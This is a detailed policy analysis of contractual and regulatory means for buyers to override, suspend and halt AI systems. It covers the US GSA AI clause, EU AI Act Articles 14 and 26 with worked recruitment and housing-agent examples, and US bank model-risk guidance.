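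It is less clear whether the final clause kept the word "intervention." Neither Zava's account of that paragraph nor Will's report on the changes since June mentions a duty to provide a means of intervening, so a buyer would be unwise to assume that the clause requires a supplier to build a halt control. An agency that needs one should specify it in the order, along with who can use it and how quickly it must work.

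A right to suspend use does not by itself halt a running system. Suppose an agency uses an LLM agent to answer letters and update case files, and a caseworker notices that it is closing files that should stay open. The contracting officer suspends use by email, but the agent continues through its queue until somebody cuts off its access. If the agency issued the agent's login credentials, its technical staff can revoke them, which is a crude but effective way to halt it. If the agent runs entirely under the supplier's account, the staff have to ask the supplier to stop it. In both cases, the files it has already closed stay closed, and the record of its actions is the best way to find them.

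### How the buyer finds out that it should suspend

GSA's clause lets the government run its own automated tests at any time on the system as its staff use it. This is better than testing the model alone, because the supplier's instructions, filters and document searches can all change how the model behaves. The March draft required the supplier to provide the tools for this testing, but according to Zava, the supplier must now make "best efforts" to provide them.

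ACT (2026), a trade association for software developers, asked that GSA describe its benchmarks for political bias when a contract is signed. The March draft had freed the government from any obligation to disclose its test data or methods. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a supplier that knows the questions can tune its model to answer them, but suppliers also cannot show that a test is faulty without seeing it. The June draft offered a compromise for the most serious cases. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government had to disclose enough for the supplier to understand a finding of non-compliance and fix the problem before termination for cause could make the supplier liable for decommissioning costs.

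The supplier must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or reduces performance or truthfulness. Zava notes that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change. If a supplier loosens a filter on 1 March and discovers the effect on 20 March, it can notify the agency on 27 March and still comply. The agency's staff would by then have relied for nearly four weeks on a version of the system that its testers had never approved. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and the harm it found.

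A supplier can also stop a system that the buyer wants to keep. Developers regularly retire old models, so an agency that has tested one version may end up using another. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to both the old model and its successor for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 days if it is minor. The agency can run its tests on both and decide whether to continue.

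Many suppliers don't control the retirement date, because they resell or build on someone else's model. GSA requires these suppliers only to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November. A contractor that took the full five business days would have told its agency on 7 October, leaving 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day evaluation if the replacement already exists and the agency has its tests ready. If a developer gave only one month's notice, the same delay would leave too little time.

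### Suppliers that do not own the model

On controllability, suppliers objected most strongly to being held responsible for something they might not be able to deliver. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, that company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance with every term, even though it might have little influence over the provider.

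The June draft divided responsibilities among the developer that trains a model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it to a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Holland & Knight (2026) called the four resulting flow-down clauses perhaps the most significant change in the draft's structure. Integrators were still dissatisfied. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), filed on behalf of companies that sell to the federal government, argued that most contractors only integrate or use LLMs. Such a company cannot guarantee that a model is politically neutral, stop the developer's staff from reviewing content, or compel the developer to reveal the model's intermediate steps.

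The Coalition also objected that GSA put the clause at the top of the contract's order of precedence, above the supplier's commercial terms. A contractor could then owe the government something that its agreement with the developer did not let it obtain. The Coalition asked that contractors be protected from liability whenever a developer refused to cooperate, and be held to commercially reasonable efforts wherever a duty depended on the developer.

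PSC (2026), a trade body for government contractors, called the requirement to pass terms on to developers of open-weight models unworkable, because these developers publish the model's parameters for anyone to download and may never deal with the contractor. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews offered GSA a simpler principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

GSA largely adopted that principle. Under the final clause, a firm counts as a subcontractor only if it furnishes supplies or services in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data, so a developer that only publishes a model does not count. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, but it now only has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and several other duties are qualified in the same or a similar way. It must also report a material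 violation within 72 hours. These changes answer the complaint about impossible promises fairly well, but they do so by lowering what the government can insist on. An agency that wants a firm commitment from the developer may have to look for a contractor that has already negotiated one.

The integrators' argument is convincing for the inside of a model but much weaker for a halt control. An integrator usually runs the application that sends requests to the model and acts on the replies. Without the developer's help, it can stop sending requests, withdraw the agent's permission to change files, or hold its actions for approval. The Coalition listed three things that integrators cannot do, and none of them concerns stopping the product. GSA could have relaxed the duties that depend on the model's owner and still kept a specific duty to provide a halt at the application level.

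Even the softened clause may reduce agencies' choice of suppliers. Palantir had urged GSA to withdraw the rule. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many improvements but warned that parts of the final text could still make it harder for technology companies to sell to the public sector.

### Who pays when the system comes out

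If the government terminates a contract for cause, it can recover some of the cost of taking the system out of service. The March draft did not limit the amount, but it held suppliers liable only if they failed to comply with the "Unbiased AI Principles", GSA's terms on truthfulness and political neutrality. The October clause caps the liability at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order. On a $2 million order, the supplier would pay at most $500,000. If replacing the tool and moving the data cost $900,000, the agency would bear the remaining $400,000.

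The cap applies after termination. The March draft did not address fees or the cost of doing the work by hand during a suspension, and neither does the suspension right that Will quotes from the final clause. An agency with a large backlog and a small staff may have the right to suspend a tool but be unable to afford to.

When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and anything it developed for the government, including fine-tuned model weights, search indexes and backups, and must document the deletion. This protects confidentiality, but the agency may need the same material to set up a replacement or investigate what went wrong. The clause allows the agency to direct otherwise in writing, which it must do before the supplier deletes the material.

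### When the buyer wants the supplier's limits removed

A buyer can use the same purchasing power to loosen restrictions on a system. GSA's March draft granted the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and required that the system not refuse a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or its AI provider. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. They would have had to lift their usage policies, and perhaps remove filters around the model, but the model could have kept any refusals it learned in training. Those refusals are hard to separate from the usage policies, because developers often train models to follow their usage policies.

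Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which develops Claude, as background to the draft. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and refused any restrictions. The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

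In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one of the two versions of that designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

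The government argues that Congress, the courts and elected officials set the limits on what the military may do, and that a private company has no mandate to add its own. It also argues that a commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that its maker will not alter or withdraw it because the maker disapproves. On this view, a buyer lacks full control of a product if the supplier can restrict it.

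In Anthropic's favor, a company is ordinarily free to decide what it sells and on what terms, and a buyer that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. A model can also be unreliable for a lawful use, and the developer may be the first to know. The designation went much further than buying from someone else, because it marked the company as a danger after it had argued openly for limits. The California court's finding of retaliation supports that complaint.

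The argument about dependence is serious, but it applies to any supplier that hosts or updates a model, including those that accept every lawful use. The government can reply that a company that has announced its objections is more likely to act on them. It is harder to say whether that justifies a formal designation or only a contract term on continuity of service. A supplier's ability to interrupt a system it hosts also matters for controllability, because it may be the buyer's quickest way to halt the system, yet it looks like a threat to the buyer once the two are in dispute.

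GSA narrowed its demand in the June draft, which limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of the particular contract. The final text also dropped most references to the "Unbiased AI Principles" and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", and asked for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the new wording was a better balance but still left an official some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The right to suspend at any time adds to that room because an agency can use it even when the product is performing well. An official could therefore threaten suspension to make a supplier change a model's answers or drop a policy.

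GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) describes separate powers over supply-chain risk. These let contracting officers temporarily remove a product during an investigation and cancel or terminate the supplier's contract if the supplier cannot reduce the risk. The risks include foreign control, cybersecurity and "government interests".

### The European model clauses

Public buyers in the EU have a voluntary template that puts more weight on the technical means of overriding and stopping a system. The Public Buyers Community, a network supported by the European Commission, published updated model contractual clauses for AI in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version turns the AI Act's human-oversight requirements into promises from the supplier to the buyer. The system must let the buyer's staff understand its limits,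 disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. GSA's March draft was far less exact, using only the word "intervention".

A public body can hold its supplier to these promises under the contract, regardless of when the corresponding duties in the Act begin to apply. The buyer attaches the clauses as a schedule to a main agreement, which covers payment, liability and similar matters. A right to suspend use without paying would normally have to come from that agreement. A city that relied on the model clauses alone might have the means to stop the system and still owe the full fee for every month it was off.

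## Override and interruption under the EU AI Act

The stop button in the European model clauses comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, which binds the supplier, while Article 26 binds the buyer. Neither article applied as of December 2026, but a system bought now may still be in use when they start to apply.

### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, public benefits, credit scoring and policing. For AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, they apply from 2 August 2028.

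Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Regulators must presume that a system meets a legal requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, says the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC then missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, and it covers quality management, not human oversight.

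The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 14, but the Digital Omnibus may narrow where the article applies. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes a new paragraph on AI in certain regulated products. It allows limits on the human-oversight requirement if the safety law for those products already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and the limits, so firms that make AI for those products don't know yet how much of Article 14 they will have to follow. This uncertainty doesn't affect firms that make recruitment software.

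Some older systems may be exempt from the duties. Under the original rule, set out in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system already on the market before 2 August 2026 has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The draft dates from May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, so buyers should check the amended Act for the current cut-off. Under such a rule, a private employer could keep using an old recruitment tool that has no halt control as long as the supplier doesn't significantly change its design.

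### How the Act divides the work

Human oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Oversight has to work when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the supplier could reasonably foresee.

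Article 14 lets the supplier provide for oversight through "either one or both" of two types of measures. The supplier can build measures into the system, when that is technically feasible, or identify measures for the buyer to carry out. For example, the supplier of a benefits tool could add a function that holds every refusal until a caseworker confirms it, or write in the manual that a second caseworker should check refusals. The second option costs the supplier almost nothing, but the buyer has to pay for the second caseworker.

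The instructions for use connect the supplier's duties to the buyer's. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German technical association VDE, explains that the supplier must include in the instructions what the buyer needs to know to oversee the system. The supplier must also assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation.

Under Article 26, as adopted in 2024, the buyer must follow the supplier's instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The buyer can organise its own staff as it likes, but it must use the oversight measures the supplier has indicated. Complying may require the buyer to hire people, which it may not realise if it signs the contract before reading the instructions.

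A buyer that must oversee an AI system therefore has to buy one that allows it. A manager with the authority to reverse a refusal of benefits can't use it if the software writes refusals straight into the payment records and offers no way to change them. Public authorities also may not start using a high-risk system that they find missing from the EU's database of such systems.

### Five things an overseer must be able to do

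Article 14(4) lists what the supplier must enable the buyer's overseers to do. First, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For instance, a caseworker might need to know that a fraud score is less reliable for self-employed people.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The European Commission's text requires awareness of the bias but not protection against it, so a supplier could argue that an on-screen warning is enough.

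The overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. A score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of fraud, or it could mean that the claim looks more suspicious than 80% of other claims. Someone who confuses the two will make bad decisions even if the system is accurate.

Point (d) is the ability to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act does not define the three verbs, but they plausibly describe different acts. Suppose the tool recommends refusing a claim. The caseworker disregards the recommendation by deciding the claim from the file. The caseworker overrides it by changing the refusal to an approval, and reverses it by reopening a refusal that has already taken effect. (The Act's "override" is therefore narrower than overriding in the general sense, which includes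 all three.)

Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output require different software. To disregard a recommendation, the caseworker only needs the tool to wait for a human decision. Overriding requires a decision field that staff can edit. Reversing requires a record of what the system did and access to the programs that send letters and money. A product that only lets staff dismiss suggestions does not provide for reversal.

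Point (e) covers the ability to intervene in the system's operation or to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Intervening could mean excluding one group of cases while the system continues with the rest.

Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene in the system "or" interrupt it, so a supplier might offer a way to intervene but no way to halt the system. The phrase "similar procedure" might also cover a telephone call to the supplier of a hosted system. But Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. Oversight is hard to describe as effective if a call takes two hours to work and the system decides a claim every ten seconds, because it would decide 720 more claims in the meantime.

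### What "appropriate and proportionate" allows

Suppliers must enable these five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". A separate paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

For some products, these words sensibly excuse the supplier from adding a special control. If a tool scores one loan application each time an employee clicks a button, the employee can stop it by not clicking. A system that scores thousands of applications overnight and sends out refusals needs a halt control, because nobody is present at each decision.

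A supplier could also use the qualification to avoid an expensive control, and the buyer may struggle to prove that the control was proportionate. The buyer's best argument is that the qualification applies to the list of five abilities and not to the basic duty in the first paragraph. Even if the supplier disputes the need for a stop button, its product must still allow effective oversight.

### Two people for a biometric match

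The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, usually from a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The buyer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two trained staff members must separately confirm the match before anyone turns the visitor away.

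EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the second check by law if they consider it disproportionate there. These are some of the uses in which a false match does the most harm.

Under Article 26, police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

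### The buyer's duty to suspend use

Article 26(5) requires the buyer to monitor the system. The buyer must suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights of the kind that market regulators act on. In that case, it must also inform the supplier or distributor and the relevant regulator "without undue delay".

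A European buyer must suspend an AI system that looks dangerous, even if the buyer's paperwork is complete and there is no proof that the system is faulty or has harmed anyone. By contrast, a US agency's duty to stop using a system under M-25-21 depends mainly on whether safeguards are missing.

The article does not specify when the buyer may start using the system again. As under the US rule, the buyer can suspend use just by instructing staff to stop using the system, so halting a hosted system still depends on the control that Article 14 requires the supplier to provide.

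Buyers must report serious incidents faster, and must immediately inform the supplier first, then the importer or distributor and the regulators. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Banks and other financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. This concession mentions only monitoring in the text the European Commission reproduces, so on a plain reading a bank must still suspend a risky credit-scoring system and report it.

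*Is Your Agent High-Risk?*, an online compliance guide, warns of fines of up to €15 million for firms that wrongly treat a high-risk system as low-risk. For a large company, the Act as adopted in 2024 raises the maximum to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. These limits apply to buyers as well as suppliers. The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but regulators cannot fine anyone for breaching Article 14 or 26 before those duties begin.

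### Guidance on building the controls

Suppliers have little official help with the details. The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. It plans others on the requirements for those systems and on the duties of suppliers and buyers. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the classification guidelines, but they were still a draft in September 2026. On its consultation page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission invited comments until 23 July 2026.

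The human oversight standard has also moved to a different document. Until early 2026, suppliers expected to find it in prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) links that draft to Article 12 of the Act, on record keeping.

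Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* and took comments until 7 October. The draft's table of contents has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for the transition to a safe state, which supports reading the verbs in Article 14 as different functions. Other clauses deal with how quickly a person must react and with cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical means of blocking matches that nobody has reviewed.

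The first edition of the standard may contain known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the two bodies may skip the final vote on an AI standard if the public enquiry goes well, and leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version. This is a reasonable way to make up lost time, but a supplier could build its controls to a text that reviewers have already criticised. Buyers may also find the standard less useful than suppliers do, since BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

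Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, gives more practical advice in a non-binding guide dated December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). It distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even those that handle many cases, because harm to people's rights can be difficult to undo. Whichever the buyer chooses, AESIA wants a mechanism that can deactivate the system immediately and expects the organisation to have a continuity plan for restoring the work the system supported.

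The guide also recommends a "forced error" mode for testing and training. The supplier builds a mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the buyer checks whether its staff notice. In one example, a system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income, and the official must spot and correct the mistake. The mode runs only in test environments, because planted errors could otherwise harm real people. It counters automation bias much better than an on-screen warning, because it shows the buyer which overseers are checking the outputs.

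AESIA's preference for having a person approve every action is stricter than the Act, and it can leave officials too little time for each decision. An official who must approve 2,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. The draft standard seems more flexible because its types of oversight include retrospective review, continuous monitoring and alerts that prompt a person to intervene. For small, easily corrected decisions, carefully reviewing a sample afterwards may well protect people better than thousands of hurried approvals. For a refusal of emergency aid, AESIA's approach is safer, but only if the agency using the AI employs enough officials.

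### A recruitment tool, from classification to controls

An employer might want a tool that reads 400 applications for a job, ranks them and recommends 20 people for interview. Annex III includes AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies. The exemptions cover systems that pose no significant risk because, for instance, they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. No exemption applies to a system that profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically.

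The European Commission's *Employment*, a set of examples based on the draft guidelines, classifies a ranking tool of this kind as high-risk, even though recruiters can review and override its recommendations, because its scores are still a primary input to the decision. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change what a system is for. It may help a supplier show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, but the Commission warns that adding a human check is not enough to exempt the system.

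US federal personnel advice takes nearly the opposite approach. Under it, an official's independent review can keep a similar tool out of the high-impact category, whereas in the EU human review is one of the duties that apply once a tool is classified as high-risk. The EU approach is better for applicants whose files the official may never open.

Some recruitment software qualifies for an exemption. The European Commission's examples include tools that check a professional licence against an official register, arrange CVs in a searchable database or schedule interviews. But a supplier cannot get the exemption by splitting a ranking tool into small modules, because the draft guidelines require modules to be assessed together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

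Once the employer knows the tool is high-risk, it can turn the five abilities into purchase requirements. Each of these controls would help meet part of Article 14, though the Act does not specifically prescribe them.

| What overseers must be able to do | What the employer could ask for |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Known error rates for different jobs and groups of applicants; an alert if one group suddenly disappears from shortlists |
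| Remain aware of automation bias | An option to hide the ranking until the recruiter has read the application; a test mode with planted errors |
| Interpret the output | An explanation of what raised or lowered each score |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Access to all 400 applications in unranked order; a way to add people to the shortlist; a delay before rejections go out |
| Intervene or interrupt | A control that stops the ranking for one vacancy or for all of them, keeps every application readable and holds all rejections |

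The delay before rejections may be the most valuable of these. A recruiter might notice, three weeks after the tool went live, that nobody with a career break has reached a shortlist. If a vacancy is still open, the recruiter can stop the ranking and reread the applications, and if the rejections have not gone out, no applicant has lost anything. Once someone else has started the job, the employer can change the record but probably cannot give the rejected applicant the job.

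The employer would also have to consider whether the pattern creates a risk of discrimination. If it does, the employer must suspend the tool and report the matter to the supplier and the regulator. It needs the system's logs to find the affected applicants. Article 26 requires it to keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the supplier hosts the tool, the employer should make sure the contract gives it access to the logs.

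Buyers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, such as applicants, must also tell those people that they are using it.

### An agent that has already acted

Article 14 is much harder to apply to an AI agent that carries out its own decisions. Suppose a city uses an agent to handle applications for emergency housing aid. The agent is high-risk because it decides who is eligible for essential public assistance. In four hours overnight, it makes 120 payments and sends 180 refusal letters before an official notices that it has been misreading household income and presses stop.

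Article 14 requires that the official be able to reverse the system's "output". Reading this to mean that the official can also start to undo the output's effects better fits the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise harm. Correcting a database entry does not help a family that has received a wrongful refusal. A supplier could still argue for a narrower reading, because the Act defines outputs as including content, recommendations and decisions. On that reading, the official only needs to be able to change each decision in the agent's own records, and money already in someone's bank account is a consequence of the output rather than part of it.

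Even on the broader reading, the Act can't require the impossible. The city can't take back a letter that an applicant has already read, and it may need help from a bank or the recipient to recover a payment. A workable reversal function would list everyone affected, cancel payments that haven't gone out, reopen the refused applications and prepare corrected letters. A person should decide whether to recover money, because a family may already have spent a mistaken payment on rent, and taking it back automatically could cause the eviction that the aid was meant to prevent.

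When the Commission considers adding new uses to the Act's high-risk list, it must take into account how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. This rule does not govern product design, but the same reasoning suggests that a supplier should not rely on reversal as the main protection against serious harm.

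The protection has to come before the agent acts. If the city's agent had held its payments and letters until staff arrived at nine, the official could have cancelled all 300 without contacting any applicants. But everyone would have to wait overnight, including people whose applications were in order. Which actions to hold depends on which mistakes are hardest to repair. The city could, for example, let urgent payments through up to a set amount and hold refusals, since a wrongful refusal can leave a family with nowhere to sleep.

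"Safe state" is also undefined. For the housing agent, it should at least mean that no new payment or letter goes out after the stop. But if the agent has just told a family that money is on its way and has not yet sent it, cancelling everything in the queue would break a promise the family is relying on. A safe halt would finish or undo such paired steps, or flag them for someone to deal with that night. The stop must also reach any scheduled tasks and other agents to which the first has passed work. The draft guidelines treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system for classification, and it would make little sense to stop only one of them.

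For some systems, doing nothing is dangerous. AESIA's other main example is a smart insulin pump that proposes each dose for a doctor to approve. If someone deactivates the software, the patient still needs insulin, so a safe state has to include another way to work out the dose. If a pump adjusted itself every few minutes, a doctor could not approve each change beforehand. The pump would need built-in safe limits and a default dose to fall back on, and the doctor would review its behaviour later.

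### Assistants and agents outside the high-risk category

Articles 14 and 26 do not cover most AI that people use at work. They apply only when the supplier intends a system for a high-risk purpose, however powerful the system is. A coding agent could do great damage by mistakenly deleting a company's customer database, but Annex III does not list writing ordinary business software as a high-risk use. The European Commission's examples of systems that are not high-risk include an assistant that plans business travel, a tool that allocates desks and an AI adviser that helps candidates improve their own CVs. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

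General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, if a supplier presents an assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's intended purpose includes those uses, which makes it high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a manager using the assistant to choose between job applicants. To avoid the high-risk classification, the supplier must describe the limits clearly and coherently in all its materials.

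The European Commission's reading stops suppliers from selling a product for every use while disclaiming responsibility for the risky ones. But the Act defines intended purpose as the use the supplier specifies, and it is hard to argue that a supplier specifies recruitment by failing to exclude it. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Hogan Lovells, in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*, expects the high-risk rules to affect far more organisations than the Act's earlier rules on banned practices and general-purpose models.

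A buyer can also make an assistant high-risk. If the supplier has properly excluded recruitment and an employer sets up the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the employer may have changed the system's intended purpose. The employer would then take on the supplier's duties, including the Article 14 duty to design the system for human oversight. Few employers could meet that duty for a model they did not build and cannot inspect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a buyer takes on these duties, so an employer that wants to rank applicants would do better to buy a product sold for that purpose.

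People affected by a system outside the high-risk category may still have rights under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the AI Act leaves intact. As adopted in 2016, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. People can use this right only against individual decisions about themselves, so a rejected applicant could have a person reconsider the application but could not make the employer switch off the tool. Article 22 also covers only solely automated decisions, so a recruiter's genuine review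 can take a decision outside it, even though a ranking tool remains high-risk under the AI Act after such a review.

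## Limits, challenge and exit in bank supervision

In the United States, no federal statute like the AI Act requires banks to be able to override or stop the AI they use. Bank supervisors work mainly through guidance, which is not law, and through examinations, in which their staff question managers and inspect the bank's records.

Much of this guidance concerns model risk. If a bank's credit model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 300 do, the bank will have charged too little interest and set aside too little money for losses. The model may be wrong, or the bank may have used a model built on homeowners' loans to assess students.

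### How guidance reaches a purchase

Examiners can ask a bank difficult questions even without a binding rule. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), supervisors typically test transactions, evaluate how suppliers affect a bank's risks, and assess whether its managers can oversee those suppliers. If they find a serious weakness, they can issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a formal criticism that the bank has to address. They can also take enforcement action against unsafe or unsound practices.

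A bank that buys a credit model it can't explain will struggle at its next examination, so its purchasing staff have reason to ask for test results, documentation and notice of changes before they sign. A supplier that refuses may lose the sale even if no law entitles the bank to what it asked for.

This pressure probably weakened in August 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued a final rule that defines an unsafe or unsound practice and sets standards for Matters Requiring Attention. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes it as a higher bar. The OCC (2026) said it wanted to focus supervisors on the most significant risks and give banks more certainty. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking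 Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap such policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

The OCC's higher threshold for criticism has some merit, since examiners who criticise every gap in the paperwork distract a bank from its larger problems. But under that threshold examiners could easily overlook a missing halt control, because its absence does the bank no harm until a system goes wrong.

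### What the 2011 guidance expected

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their earlier guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. It is no longer in force, but banks spent fifteen years building their procedures around it.

Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them corrected. Reviewers needed competence, the right incentives and enough influence inside the bank. A reviewer whose bonus depends on lending more has a reason to overlook a model that approves too many loans. Effective challenge should give the bank a reason to stop a model and someone with enough standing to insist on it, but it does not itself stop the model.

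In the 2011 guidance, the agencies expected bank staff to override some of a model's outputs by ignoring, altering or reversing them, and told banks to record the reasons and analyse the results. For example, if loan officers approved 100 applicants whom the model had rejected, and those borrowers repaid better than the ones it had accepted, the model was probably missing something relevant to repayment. Frequent or consistently successful overrides were often a sign that the bank should revise the model.

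If reviewers found significant deficiencies in a model, the guidance also called for the bank to prohibit or tightly restrict its use until the deficiencies were fixed. The bank was to reject a model whose faults were too severe to fix. The staff who controlled model risk needed the authority to restrict a model's use.

The agencies expected a bank that bought a model from a supplier to have a contingency plan for replacing it if the supplier withdrew it or stopped supporting it. They also expected the bank's own staff to know as much about the model as possible.

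None of these is a mechanism for halting a model. Leaving one out made sense for most of the models banks used in 2011, which produced numbers for people or other software to act on. A credit score does nothing by itself, so a bank can stop its effects by no longer using it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that both makes a decision and carries it out.

### The April 2026 replacement

The replacement, issued on 17 April 2026 as SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

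The agencies now define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Simple arithmetic and purely rule-based software fall outside the definition. The agencies also define model risk as potential adverse "financial" consequences, whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences generally and mentioned damage to a bank's reputation. Wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant still matters under other laws, but it counts as model risk only if it could cost the bank money.

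How closely a bank should oversee a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its importance to the bank's decisions. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for changes, which leaves its reviewers more time for the models that could do the most damage. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model annually.

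Validation, which checks that a model performs as expected, generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. They continue to want effective challenge from reviewers with enough independence and standing to bring about changes.

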